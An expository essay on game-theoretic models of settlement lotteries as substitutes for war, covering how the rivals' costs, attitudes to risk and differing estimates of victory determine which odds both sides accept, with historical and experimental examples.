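# Setting the odds of a lottery that replaces a fight when the rivals disagree about who would win

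## An indivisible prize, a war and a lottery in its place

A settlement lottery is a binding random draw that awards a prize to one of two rivals who would otherwise go to war over it. It suits an indivisible prize, which one side gets whole and the other does not get at all. A throne is the usual example. When Charles II of Spain died childless in November 1700, two princes had claims to his crown: Philip of Anjou, who was a grandson of Louis XIV of France and the heir named in Charles's will, and Archduke Charles of Austria. Diplomats could divide the Spanish possessions in Italy and the Netherlands, and had already signed treaties to do so, but Spain could have only one king. The war over the succession began in 1701 and ended in 1714.

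Chance played a considerable part in the war. By 1709 the archduke's allies had forced France onto the defensive, yet Philip had secured his position in Spain. Then in 1711 the archduke became Holy Roman Emperor, and a new British government began negotiating an exit from the war. Philip kept the throne. By then the two coalitions had suffered more than a million casualties, including those from disease, France was financially exhausted, and Spain gave up Milan, Naples, Sardinia, Sicily and the Spanish Netherlands. The powers were also fighting over trade and territory, so the case is only roughly a contest for one indivisible thing. For the crown, though, the war worked like a lottery in which both winner and loser suffered ruinous losses. A draw in 1700 would also have produced one king and one disappointed claimant, with almost no loss of life or money.

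### Why rational rivals fight at all

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) treats this waste as the central puzzle about war. Both sides know beforehand that fighting will bring losses. Whatever the war's outcome, both would have done better to agree to it at the start and avoid those losses. Leaders may be irrational, or may enjoy the gains of a war while their soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Fearon sets those cases aside and asks why leaders who weigh the losses properly might still fight. He argues that an explanation must show why the two sides could not find an outcome they both preferred to war, not just why war looked attractive to each.

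In Fearon's example, two players can agree on a split of $100 and keep it, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The costs of war create this range of peaceful bargains. Fearon proves that such a range always exists under three assumptions: there is some true probability that one side would win, neither side likes risk for its own sake, and the stake can be divided as finely as anyone wants. He then offers three explanations for why rational rivals might still fail to reach or keep a bargain in that range.

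One explanation is private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it. A government knows things about its own army and willingness to fight that its rival does not, and it gains by seeming tougher than it is, because a tough opponent gets better terms. The rival therefore learns little by asking. On 18 July 1914 the German secretary of state, Jagow, wrote that "there is certain to be some blustering in St ..." Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin, where leaders knew that Russia would have had reason to give it even if it did not intend to fight.

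Another explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see a bargain they prefer to war but at least one of them would later have reason to break it. Fearon's example is a pair of gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can convincingly promise not to. Armies can face the same problem. Suppose that whichever side attacks first wins 70% of the time, and that war does each side damage worth a tenth of the prize. Each side then needs at least 60% of the prize to refrain from attacking, and no division gives both that much. Similarly, a rising power cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength, so a neighbour it will soon outgrow may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

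The remaining explanation is indivisibility. A dispute may admit only a few outcomes, none of which falls inside the band. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains much. Most disputes have several dimensions, and rivals can trade one issue against another or pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Where an issue has only two outcomes, the rivals could take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia dons apparently avoided costly internal wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts among the families. He concedes that states seldom do anything similar. Before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, doubtless nobody thought of having rival candidates for the Spanish throne reign in alternate years, since the idea would have offended too many conventions to work domestically. But he thinks the obstacle in such a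 case lies in domestic politics rather than in the issue itself.

### A draw with the war's own odds

Fearon discusses drawing lots in only a few sentences. Another political scientist, Robert Powell, developed the idea into an argument in his 2006 paper *War as a Commitment Problem*. Suppose a territory must go whole to either side A or side B. War gives it to A with probability *p* and destroys a fraction *d* of its value, so fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. If the two sides instead hold a lottery that A wins with the same probability *p*, it is worth *p* to A and 1 − *p* to B, which is more for both whenever war destroys anything. With *p* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.2, fighting is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B, while the lottery is worth 0.60 and 0.40. The gains add up to 0.20, the share of the value that war would have destroyed.

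So even when the prize is indivisible, there are settlements that both sides prefer to war. Powell concludes that indivisibility does not explain war on its own. If rivals fight over an indivisible thing when they could have drawn lots for it, it must be because they could not commit themselves to obey the draw, which leaves two of Fearon's three explanations. However complicated the war would be, it would give each side some chance of the prize and some losses, so both would do better with a draw that gave them the same chances without the losses. This holds even for rivals who enjoy a gamble, whom Fearon's assumptions exclude, because the draw offers them the same gamble.

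*Applications*, a 2023 set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the bargaining model of war, still takes the older view, listing indivisible goods as a separate cause of war alongside uncertainty and shifting power. Powell's logic seems stronger, but only under a condition that he confines to a footnote. His argument assumes complete information, which implies that both sides attach the same probability to each outcome of the war. His analogy to a contract dispute needs the same condition. He writes that the parties will prefer binding arbitration to a costly lawsuit as long as their chances are roughly what they would be in court. But suppose A's lawyer puts A's chances in court at 70% and B's lawyer puts B's at 60%. Then "the same chances as in court" no longer specifies a single number, and "the same odds as the war" has the same problem when the rivals disagree about who would win.

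### Obeying the draw and agreeing on its odds

A settlement lottery can fail in two ways. The loser may refuse to give up the prize, or the rivals may never agree on the odds. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving advanced AI, illustrates the refusal with two countries that contest an indivisible holy site. Both would rather draw lots than fight, but once the draw has named a winner, the loser has no reason to concede unless an earlier commitment holds it to the result. Rivals have sometimes secured such a commitment by making concessions to a stronger power. In 1291, when thirteen men claimed the vacant crown of Scotland, the Scots feared a civil war and let Edward I of England preside over the judgment. They gave him control of the principal royal castles while he heard the case, which gave him some means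 of enforcing a verdict, and most of them had to acknowledge him as their overlord.

We assume from here on that both sides would obey the draw, for whatever reason, so only the odds remain to be chosen. A's chance of winning the draw is *q*, and B's is 1 − *q*. Each side will sign only if its chance in the draw is at least as good as what it expects from fighting, after subtracting the costs of war.

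In *The Heimskringla*, the Icelandic historian Snorre Sturlason tells how the kings of Norway and Sweden met in about 1020 and agreed to throw dice for a district that had belonged sometimes to one realm and sometimes to the other. The Swedish king threw two sixes, and Olaf of Norway matched him. The Swede threw two sixes again, but then one of Olaf's dice came up six and the other split in two and showed seven. Olaf took the district, and the kings parted the dearest of friends. Snorre wrote some two centuries after the event and the split die is surely legend, but it is believable that the kings agreed to let the highest throw win, which gave each an even chance. The saga doesn't explain why the odds should be even. A king who expected to win a war nine times in ten should have refused those terms, unless he also expected the war to cost him at least 40% of what the district was worth to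 him.

The same question arises for AI agents. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a June 2026 post, DiGiovanni suggests that they may bargain over computing power, legal settlements or the specification of a successor they train jointly. They might also be able to make credible commitments that humans can't, which would help them keep to a lottery's result. The model leaves out private information. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects AIs and humans to be especially likely to disagree about the chance of victory, partly because AI capabilities are so hard to measure.

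### Estimates, evidence and what each side knows

A probability estimate is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly someone expects an event. A government that puts its chance of winning a war at 0.7 would regard 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it wins. Each side's win estimate, pA for A and pB for B, is the probability it assigns to its own victory. If pA is 0.7 and pB is 0.3, the two sides agree on the odds.

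A prior is an estimate of a probability before a particular piece of evidence arrives, and a posterior is the estimate afterwards. Suppose A initially thinks B's army is equally likely to be strong or weak, and then a scout reports that it looks strong. Suppose also that scouts give that report for 90% of strong armies and 30% of weak ones. Among 100 armies, half of them strong, A would expect scouts to report that 60 look strong, made up of 45 strong armies and 15 weak ones. A's probability that B is strong therefore rises from a prior of 0.5 to a posterior of 45/60, or 0.75.

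The scout's report is private information, known to only one side, until A shares it. Game theorists use the word type for what a side privately knows about its own strength or costs. In a simple case, each side is either strong or weak, with equal and independent chance, and knows only its own type. Equally strong sides each win half the time, a strong side beats a weak one 80% of the time, and war costs each side 0.1 of the prize's value. A strong side is equally likely to face a strong or a weak rival, so it estimates its chance of winning at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. A weak side's estimate is 0.35. If both sides are strong, each puts its own chance at 0.65, although the true chances must add up to 1. A type can include resolve as well as strength. Powell describes Britain and Germany in 1939 as types that would apparently have fought each other even without any uncertainty between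 them.

The two strong sides have made no error. They start from the same probabilities and differ only because each has seen something hidden from the other. More generally, the common prior assumption implies that rivals with the same information would hold the same probabilities. Fearon takes this assumption from the game theorist John Harsanyi and includes it in his definition of rationality. If two general staffs read identical reports and still disagree, he attributes it to bounded rationality, a limited ability to work through a complicated problem. This standard is strict, because people with different priors can disagree after reading the same report without either making an arithmetic mistake. If A's prior that B's army is strong is 0.5 and an observer's is 0.8, the same scout's report that moves A to 0.75 moves the observer to about 0.92.

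A fact is common knowledge between two people when both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. If two spies separately bring two kings the same report, both kings know what it says, but neither knows that the other does. The report would be common knowledge if a herald read it aloud to both kings in one room. Fearon notes that the mathematician Robert Aumann concluded from Harsanyi's doctrine that rational rivals cannot have common knowledge that their estimates differ. In the example, two strong sides can each keep an estimate of 0.65 only while the other's estimate is hidden. Once both estimates are disclosed and believed, each side learns that its rival is strong too, and both estimates fall to one half.

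## The range of odds both sides accept

Suppose for now that both sides think A would win the war with probability *p*. Count the whole prize as 1 for each side and nothing as 0, and let cA and cB be each side's war cost as a fraction of the value it puts on the prize. Fighting is then worth *p* − cA to A, and a draw that A wins with chance *q* is worth *q*, so A prefers the draw whenever *q* is above *p* − cA. For B, fighting is worth 1 − *p* − cB and the draw is worth 1 − *q*, so B prefers the draw whenever *q* is below *p* + cB. The acceptable range therefore runs from *p* − cA to *p* + cB. Fearon derives the same two limits for the shares of a divisible prize. The range is cA + cB wide, the total cost of the war, so some odds will suit both sides as long as war costs them anything.

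If *p* is 0.8 and war costs each side 0.1, the range is 0.7 to 0.9. A fair coin falls outside it. A would refuse a coin toss, which is worth 0.5 to it, because war is worth 0.7, although B would gladly take 0.5 in place of 0.1. A rival who refuses a coin toss may still accept a lottery with different odds. If the two draw from an urn of ten balls, eight of them marked for A, the draw is worth 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, and each does better than it would by fighting.

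A fair coin suits both sides only if they are fairly evenly matched, or if war would be expensive enough to make up for the difference in strength. *When Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2014) mentions several modern uses of even draws, most of them between equals. Some jurisdictions flip a coin when two candidates tie, or when two companies submit equal bids for a government contract. The auction houses Sotheby's and Christie's once played rock-paper-scissors for the right to sell $17.8 million worth of art.

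When one side is very likely to win a war, the range can extend to giving that side the prize with certainty. If *p* is 0.95 and war would cost B 0.1, fighting is worth −0.05 to B, so B would rather give up the prize than fight for it. Both sides then accept every *q* from A's minimum up to 1.

The range also leaves open which odds the two sides will choose. In the example with *p* = 0.8, odds of 0.7 would leave A no better off than war and give B the whole saving of 0.2, while odds of 0.9 would do the reverse. The war's own odds, *q* = *p*, let each side keep exactly what it would have spent on fighting. Another standard rule is Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over disagreement, and here that is the midpoint of the range. The two rules agree when war costs are equal. If war would cost A 0.05 and B 0.15, the range is 0.75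 to 0.95, and Nash's solution gives A odds of 0.85 rather than 0.8 because A has less to fear from a fight. (A side whose costs are private would for the same reason like to seem less afraid than it is.)

### A more valuable prize

War costs enter the range as fractions of the prize, so the range depends on what the prize is worth as well as on how destructive the war would be. Suppose a war would cost each side $10 billion. If the prize is worth $100 billion to each of them, both costs are 0.1 and the range, with *p* still at 0.8, is 0.7 to 0.9. If the prize is worth $500 billion to each, both costs fall to 0.02 and the range narrows to 0.78 to 0.82. Conversely, Fearon points out that two states with little to gain from beating each other have large costs in this sense even if neither expects to suffer much damage. If the sides value the prize differently, at $500 billion for A and $100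 billion for B, the range is 0.78 to 0.9.

So the rivals have least room for error about *p* when the stakes are highest, provided that the damage stays the same as the stakes rise. But damage often grows with the stakes. If war destroys a fixed fraction of the territory's value, as in Powell's model, the range stays the same however much the territory is worth. With *p* at 0.6 and a fifth of the value destroyed, the range is 0.48 to 0.68, whether the territory is a village or a province. The contest that Kimbrough and colleagues use, a standard model in which rivals spend money to raise their chances of winning, behaves similarly because each side's spending rises in proportion to the prize.

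### Attitudes to risk

Disliking risk does not change the odds a side will accept in a lottery for an indivisible prize, as long as the cost of war is a fixed loss of utility, the same for winner and loser. Utility is a number for how much a side wants an outcome, and a side that maximises expected utility picks the gamble with the higher average utility. Economists represent dislike of risk by the way utility rises between the worst and best outcomes. For example, a risk-averse government would value half a province at more than half the value of the whole. An indivisible prize has no outcomes in between, so only the values of winning and losing matter. If winning counts as 1 and losing as 0, a lottery that a side wins with probability *q* has expected utility *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q*. War is a gamble between the same two outcomes with a constant subtracted, so it is worth *p* − cA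 whatever the side's attitude to risk.

If the rivals divide the prize, their attitudes to risk do matter. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a set of mathematics lecture notes from Florida State University, gives an example in which one nation wins a war with probability 0.4, the other wins with probability 0.6, and each loses 0.2 of the territory's full value by fighting, whoever wins. If both are neutral about risk, they will accept any division that gives the first nation between 20% and 60% of the territory. If both like risk so much that half the territory is worth only a quarter as much to them as the whole, the first nation needs at least 45% and the second will concede at most 37%, so no division satisfies both. However much they like risk, both would still accept a draw for the whole territory that gives the first nation a chance of winning between 0.2 and 0.6.

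Risk aversion may not have a clear meaning for stakes of this kind. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, points out that the economic definition compares a gamble with its average payout, so it requires a goal that can be measured in amounts, like money. Most foreign-policy decisions have no such scale. Even where one exists, the choice of scale can determine whether someone counts as risk-averse. O'Neill describes an investor who likes risk when the return is written as an annual interest rate but dislikes it when the same return is written as wealth after ten years. We can average having the throne and not having it only by assigning each a utility, so calling a claimant risk-averse about the crown doesn't help to set the odds.

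Experimenters have tried to apply the two-outcome argument by paying people in chances of winning one fixed prize instead of in money. Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut (2008), in *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences*, explain that someone who maximises expected utility should then act as if neutral about risk, whatever their attitude to money. In the auctions they review, people who had already bid under this scheme came close to risk neutrality. Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, had much less success. They gave 119 participants tokens each worth a 1% chance of five euros. In one task, participants could take 38 tokens for certain or choose among three coin flips, the best of which paid either 72 or 16 tokens, an average of 44. Only 34% chose that flip. In a second task, only 17% chose as a risk-neutral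 person would, and the choices closely resembled those people had made for money in the same laboratory.

This limits how well the argument describes people, although it matters more for war than for the settlement lottery. The tokens gave participants a gamble whose prize was another gamble, and most participants evidently did not multiply the two probabilities together. A settlement lottery has only one stage, with a single probability. A war is more like the tokens, because a government has to combine the chances of many battles, sieges and alliances to estimate *p*.

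### When the costs come out of wealth

The other condition was that war reduces the winner's utility by the same amount as the loser's. This fails if each side pays for the war from its wealth, because a given sum usually matters more to a side that has little left. Suppose A has wealth of 100, the prize is worth 300, war costs A 36, and A would win with probability 0.6. A would have 364 after winning a war and 64 after losing one, compared with 400 after winning the lottery and 100 after losing it. If A is risk-neutral, war is worth 0.6 × 364 + 0.4 × 64 = 244 and the lottery is worth 100 + 300*q*, so A needs *q* to be at least 0.48. The earlier formula gives the same result, since 36 is 0.12 of the prize.

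Now suppose A is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of its wealth. War gives A an expected utility of 0.6 × √364 + 0.4 × √64, or about 14.65. The draw gives it 20*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 + 10*q*, so the lowest *q* A will accept is about 0.465, slightly below the 0.48 it would need if it were risk-neutral. The minimum falls because the war's cost of 36 lowers A's utility by 0.92 if it wins and by 2 if it loses, an average of 0.135 of the utility A gains from the prize, compared with 0.12 for a risk-neutral side. If B has the same wealth, costs and attitude to risk, the maximum *q* it will concede rises from 0.72 to about 0.757. B's limit moves more than A's because B is more likely to lose the war, and the cost lowers utility more for the loser.

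Risk aversion can also raise the odds a side needs to accept the lottery. If A would win the war with probability 0.9, it needs odds of 0.78 when it is neutral about risk and about 0.797 with square-root utility, because war is now a safer choice for A than the lottery. With these numbers, risk aversion raises the odds A needs when its probability of winning the war is above about 0.74.

Bargaining theorists have studied the simplest form of this case, where disagreement brings a certain payoff. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2024) describes two players who must award an indivisible dollar to one of them and who get 25 cents each if they cannot agree. A risk-neutral player would accept any chance above 25%. One with square-root utility would insist on at least 50%, because losing the draw means losing a safe 25 cents. When each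 player knows the other's attitude to risk, every standard bargaining solution gives the more risk-averse player the better odds. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) showed that risk aversion can be an advantage when an agreement is a lottery that may leave a player worse off than disagreement would, although under Nash's solution it is a disadvantage in riskless bargains. The result carries over only partly to war, because disagreement there is a gamble too, and losing a war leaves a side worse off than losing a draw.

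People may also dislike a gamble because they do not know its probabilities. O'Neill distinguishes this attitude, called ambiguity aversion, from risk aversion, and cites several experiments that found no correlation between the two. Ambiguity aversion favours the lottery because its odds are known, unlike those of a war. Suppose both sides think A's chance of victory could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, each loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, and each judges the war by the figure that is worse for itself. A will then accept a lottery that gives it a chance as low as 0.6, and B will accept any chance for A up to 1.

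### The fair coin in the laboratory

Kimbrough and colleagues tested the range directly. They had 180 students at a private American university compete in pairs for a prize of 100 francs, an experimental currency worth four US cents a franc. In a fight, each player chose to spend between 0 and 100 francs on tickets in a draw for the prize. The stronger player got more tickets for each franc. The strengths were 4 to 1 in some sessions and 3 to 2 in others. Neither player, win or lose, got their spending back. In half the sessions, the pair could first agree to toss a fair coin for the prize, and the computer enforced the result. If either refused, they fought.

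Each session lasted 30 rounds. Participants kept the same opponent and role, strong or weak, for 15 rounds, then switched roles and got a new opponent. The experimenters paid them for four rounds chosen at random.

In this game, if each player's spending is the best response to the other's, both spend the same amount. The stronger player's chance of winning, *p*, then depends only on the ratio of strengths. It is 0.8 at 4 to 1 and 0.6 at 3 to 2. Each player spends a fraction *p*(1 − *p*) of the prize, which is 16 francs at 4 to 1 and 24 francs at 3 to 2. The stronger player's expected payoff from fighting is therefore 80 − 16 = 64 francs in the first case and 60 − 24 = 36 francs in the second. The weaker player's expected payoffs are 4 and 16 francs.

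With these payoffs, when the players' strengths are 4 to 1, the stronger player needs at least a 0.64 chance of winning the lottery, and the weaker player will concede up to 0.96. When their strengths are 3 to 2, the range is 0.36 to 0.84. An even chance is outside the first range and well inside the second, so Kimbrough and colleagues predicted that the very unequal pairs would always fight and the more equal pairs never would. In their model, the stronger player should accept a fair coin flip only if its chance of winning a fight is at most about 71%, which makes it at most about 2.4 times as strong as its opponent.

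| | Strengths 4 to 1 | Strengths 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable range for the stronger player's odds | 0.64 to 0.96 | 0.36 to 0.84 |
| Predicted use of the coin | 0% | 100% |
| Actual use of the coin | about 37% | about 60% |
| Average surplus without the coin (francs) | 54.8 | 44.9 |
| Average surplus with the coin (francs) | 76.1 | 75.8 |
| Predicted surplus with the coin (francs) | 68 | 100 |

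The surplus is the prize minus what both players spent on fighting. The coin raised it by 39% in the very unequal pairs and by 69% in the more equal ones. (The paper's text says the coin was used 40% and 63% of the time, but its results table lists 63% and 40% as the conflict rates, and the surpluses fit the table.) Nearly all of the gain came from avoiding fights. When players did fight, they spent about as much as players who had never had a coin.

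As predicted, more equal pairs used the coin more often, but the difference was smaller than expected. Pairs at 4 to 1 should never have tossed the coin but did so more than a third of the time, while pairs at 3 to 2 should always have tossed it but fought two times in five. It was usually the stronger player who refused the coin, 60% of the time at 4 to 1 and 33% at 3 to 2, against 6% and 13% for the weaker player. At 4 to 1, the stronger players also refused more often as the rounds went by.

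Kimbrough and colleagues offer two explanations. They had predicted that players would use the coin either never or every time, so any mistake or whim could only move the results towards the middle. The stronger player also had little reason to choose carefully. By fighting rather than tossing, it expected to gain only 14 francs at 4 to 1 and to lose only 14 at 3 to 2. Fighting would cost the weaker player 46 francs at 4 to 1 and 34 at 3 to 2, and the weaker players kept much closer to the prediction.

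Overspending may also have made stronger players more willing to accept the coin. Without the coin, the very unequal pairs spent a combined 45 francs or so per fight, compared with the 32 the model predicts, and the stronger players earned about 55 francs on average instead of the predicted 64. If they expected to earn about 55 francs from a fight, their minimum odds were about 0.55, and a fair coin was only slightly worse than fighting. But overspending cannot be the whole explanation, because stronger players who refused the coin earned nearly 62 francs from the fights that followed.

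The experiment is good evidence that a binding draw can replace costly fights, and that people will often accept one on terms slightly worse than they could get by fighting. It is weaker evidence about how rivals would choose the odds, because the experimenters fixed them at one half. In the 4 to 1 game, a coin weighted to give the stronger player a 0.8 chance of winning would have been worth 16 francs more to each player than a fight. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that bargaining over the odds might extend the gains to more unequal pairs. Their participants would have found it easy to start such bargaining, because the instructions told both players how many tickets each franc would buy, so they could work out the same *p*. Rivals on the brink of war have to estimate their own chances of winning, and the two estimates may add up to more than 1.

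## When both sides expect to win

When the rivals disagree about *p*, each side's limit on the odds depends on its own win estimate. A needs *q* to be at least pA − cA, and B will concede at most 1 − pB + cB. Some odds suit both sides when A's minimum is no higher than B's maximum:

pA − cA ≤ 1 − pB + cB, which rearranges to pA + pB − 1 ≤ cA + cB.

The optimism gap, pA + pB − 1, is the amount by which the sum of the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning exceeds 1. Both sides can accept the same lottery odds only if this gap is no larger than their combined costs of war.

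Suppose pA is 0.7 and pB is 0.6, so the gap is 0.3. If war costs each side 0.1, A needs odds of at least 0.6 and B will concede at most 0.5, so there is no lottery both sides would accept. If war costs each side 0.2, A's minimum falls to 0.5 and B's maximum rises to 0.6, so both sides would accept any odds from 0.5 to 0.6. The width of this range is the combined costs minus the gap, here 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

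When the prize is so valuable that war costs each side only 0.02 of its value, no lottery is acceptable to both sides if they put their own chances of winning at 0.53 and 0.52.

Mutual optimism does not require both sides to think they will probably win. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, point out that their estimates only have to be inconsistent, as when A says 0.85 and B says 0.4, which add up to more than 1. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, models unequal rivals of this kind. The strong country hopes its enemy cannot survive the first battle, while the weak one has hopes of its own because each side has private information about capabilities and resolve. Estimates can also add up to less than 1, which widens the range of odds both sides will accept. If both put their chances at 0.4 and war costs each 0.1, that range runs from 0.3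 to 0.7.

Scholars call this explanation of war mutual optimism and usually credit it to the historian Geoffrey Blainey. In *The Causes of War*, Blainey argued that when a crisis ends in war, it is usually because the two sides have "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power" (quoted in Slantchev and Tarar 2011, *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*). In 1979 Donald Wittman applied similar reasoning to how wars end, arguing that the two sides fight on until their estimates are close enough for a settlement. Blainey attributed much of the optimism to national moods with no basis in fact, and optimism of that kind can easily survive a crisis. It is less obvious how optimism survives between rational rivals, because each should wonder why the other is also willing to fight.

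### Two strong sides and a fair coin

In the earlier example of strong and weak sides, called the two-type example from here on, a strong side prefers war to a fair coin when war costs are 0.1. It beats a weak side with probability 0.8 but estimates its chance against an unknown rival at 0.65. Subtracting the costs makes war worth 0.55 to it, compared with 0.5 for the coin.

If both sides are strong, the optimism gap is 0.3, which exceeds the combined costs of 0.2. A needs odds of at least 0.55 and B will concede at most 0.45, so no lottery is acceptable to both. They fight, and since each actually has an even chance of winning, each expects 0.4 on average from the war, compared with 0.5 from a coin toss.

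### What a rival's refusal reveals

Fey and Ramsay argue that two rational sides would not fight in this situation. They introduce the argument with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number gains 1, the lower loses 1, and each player pays a fee of less than 1/6. If either declines, neither gains or loses anything.

Suppose Alice rolls a 4. Against a random roll she wins three times in six and loses twice, so the game seems to be worth 1/6 before the fee. But Bob can do the same calculation and will play only with a 4 or higher, and against those rolls Alice can at best tie. So neither should play with a 4. But if they play only with a 5 or 6, a 5 can at best tie too. If they play only with a 6, they always tie and lose the fee, so nobody plays, whatever the roll.

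Their theorem applies this reasoning to war under the following premises:

- The rivals have a common prior, so their estimates differ only because they have different information.
- Both process their information rationally.
- War wastes something, and the settlement does not.
- War happens only if both sides stand firm. Either can bring about the settlement by choosing to negotiate, whatever the other does.
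- The terms of the settlement may depend on how strong the sides really are, but not on how they behave in the crisis.
- War is a public event, so it is common knowledge when it occurs.

Under these premises, Fey and Ramsay prove that no war occurs in equilibrium, meaning when each side does the best it can given its information and the other's strategy. They consider all the situations in which the two sides would fight. In each, both sides must expect at least as much from war, after its costs, as from the settlement. Because war is public, both know when they are in one of these situations, so the same must hold on average across all of them. When the two sides' averages are added together, their chances of winning sum to 1, and so do their shares of the settlement. The total from war, 1 minus the costs, would therefore have to be at least 1, which is impossible.

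In the two-type example, suppose the rivals settle by tossing a fair coin unless both refuse. Suppose also that strong sides refuse and weak sides accept. A strong side's refusal then leads to war only if its rival also refuses, which only a strong rival would do. Against a strong rival, war is worth 0.4 and the coin toss is worth 0.5. The strong side should therefore accept the coin toss, even though it put its chances of winning at 0.65 before taking this into account.

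Fey and Ramsay show that the theorem still holds if leaders make some errors in reasoning, such as ignoring bad news or failing to draw a conclusion from the absence of a warning. But they accept that some pairs of different priors would lead to war.

Serena (2019), in *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism*, studies another mistake. A side correctly judges how strong its rivals may be and how often it would win, but does not connect the two. Suppose two players each own either 100 or nothing, with equal chance, and the winner of a war takes everything. A rich player wins half the time against another rich player and 80% of the time against a poor one. Leaving aside the costs of war, it should expect 0.5 × 200 = 100 against a rich rival and 0.8 × 100 = 80 against a poor one, or 90 on average. If it instead multiplies its average chance of winning, 0.65, by the average spoils, 150,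 it expects 97.5, which is too high because the spoils are larger against the rival it is less likely to beat.

This error disappears when the prize is worth the same whoever the rival is, as a throne is. But a related error would prevent peace in the two-type example. If a strong side saw no connection between a rival's refusal and the rival's strength, it would keep its estimate of 0.65 and refuse the coin flip.

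### When either side can start the war

Slantchev and Tarar object to the premise that either side can impose peace. Suppose each side would win a war half the time and lose a quarter of the prize's value by fighting, so war is worth 0.25 of the prize to each. The only possible settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2. The second side would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's rule the first can choose to negotiate, and the second then has to accept 0.2. Both sides know the exact chances, so a lack of optimism doesn't explain the peace. In the *Online Appendix* to their article, Slantchev and Tarar (2010) remark that if this rule held, the United States could have defeated the insurgents in Iraq by declining to fight them.

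The rule in the two-type example can be changed so that the rivals toss the coin only if both accept it, and otherwise fight. A strong side that refuses then fights every rival. It gets 0.7 against a weak rival and 0.4 against a strong one, an average of 0.55. If it accepts while other strong sides refuse, it still fights the strong rivals for 0.4 and gets only 0.5 from the coin against the weak ones, an average of 0.45. If other strong sides accept too, it gets 0.5 from the coin against everyone, still less than 0.55. A strong side therefore refuses whatever it expects other strong sides to do. A weak side accepts, because its choice matters only when its rival also accepts. That rival must be weak, and a war between two weak sides is worth 0.4 to each, less than the 0.5 each gets from the coin.

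| A and B | Win estimates | Odds both accept on those estimates | If war needs two refusals | If war needs one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, strong | 0.65, 0.65 | none | coin | war |
| Strong, weak | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.75 | coin | war |
| Weak, strong | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25 to 0.45 | coin | war |
| Weak, weak | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.75 | coin | coin |

Beliefs, costs and strengths are the same under both rules, but the first produces no wars and the second produces a war in three of the four pairings. The rules differ in when a strong side's choice matters. If war needs two refusals, its choice matters only when the rival has refused, which means the rival is strong. If one refusal is enough, its choice matters only when the rival has accepted and is therefore weak.

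The second rule fits a settlement lottery better because a binding draw needs both sides' consent, while either side can usually attack without the other's. Fey and Ramsay's rule fits a duel, which needs both people to turn up, or a dispute in which an outside power can stop either side from attacking alone.

Fey and Ramsay also illustrate their argument with a hot line. If two countries can still talk when it is common knowledge that they are about to fight, at least one will want to call with a proposal that the other will accept. This seems to help the two strong sides. After both have refused the coin, each can infer that the other is strong, both estimates fall to 0.5, and odds from 0.4 to 0.6 become acceptable.

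But if sides could refuse and still get the coin toss later, weak sides would refuse too. A weak side that accepts at once risks an attack by a strong rival, which is worth only 0.1 to it. If it acts strong instead, it could hope for a coin toss worth 0.5. Once weak sides also refuse, a refusal no longer reveals strength, and the strong side's estimate goes back to 0.65. Slantchev and Tarar contrast this with trade in a risky asset, the setting in which economists first proved theorems like Fey and Ramsay's. A trader who expects to lose declines, so an offer to trade is good evidence of confidence. In a crisis, a weak side may also threaten to fight, hoping for concessions.

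The other disputed premise is that behaviour cannot affect the terms of the settlement. The *Online Appendix* shows that even a very small effect can make war possible again, even if either side can impose peace. Suppose a side gains an extra 0.01 of the prize whenever its rival is the one to ask for talks, and would be 0.3 worse off in a war than under the settlement. It will then stand firm if it thinks the chance that its rival will fight is below about 3%, but sometimes the rival will fight and there will be a war.

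### An offer worth the risk of war

So far the odds have been fixed at one half. Slantchev and Tarar let one side choose the terms. Their model is about dividing a prize, but the same arithmetic works for lottery odds. Suppose A is strong and both sides know it, but only B knows whether B is strong or weak. A proposes odds once, and B either accepts them or fights. War is worth 0.4 to a strong B and 0.1 to a weak one.

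If A proposes odds of 0.6 for itself, both types of B accept. If it proposes 0.9, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, which leaves A with 0.4. The bolder proposal is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65 to A, more than the safe 0.6. A therefore knowingly takes an even chance of war. This is the risk-return trade-off: a side accepts some risk of war in exchange for better terms if the rival turns out to be weak. The bolder proposal pays as long as A puts the chance that B is strong below

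0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6,

where 0.3 is the difference between a strong and a weak B's chances of winning and 0.2 is the combined cost of war.

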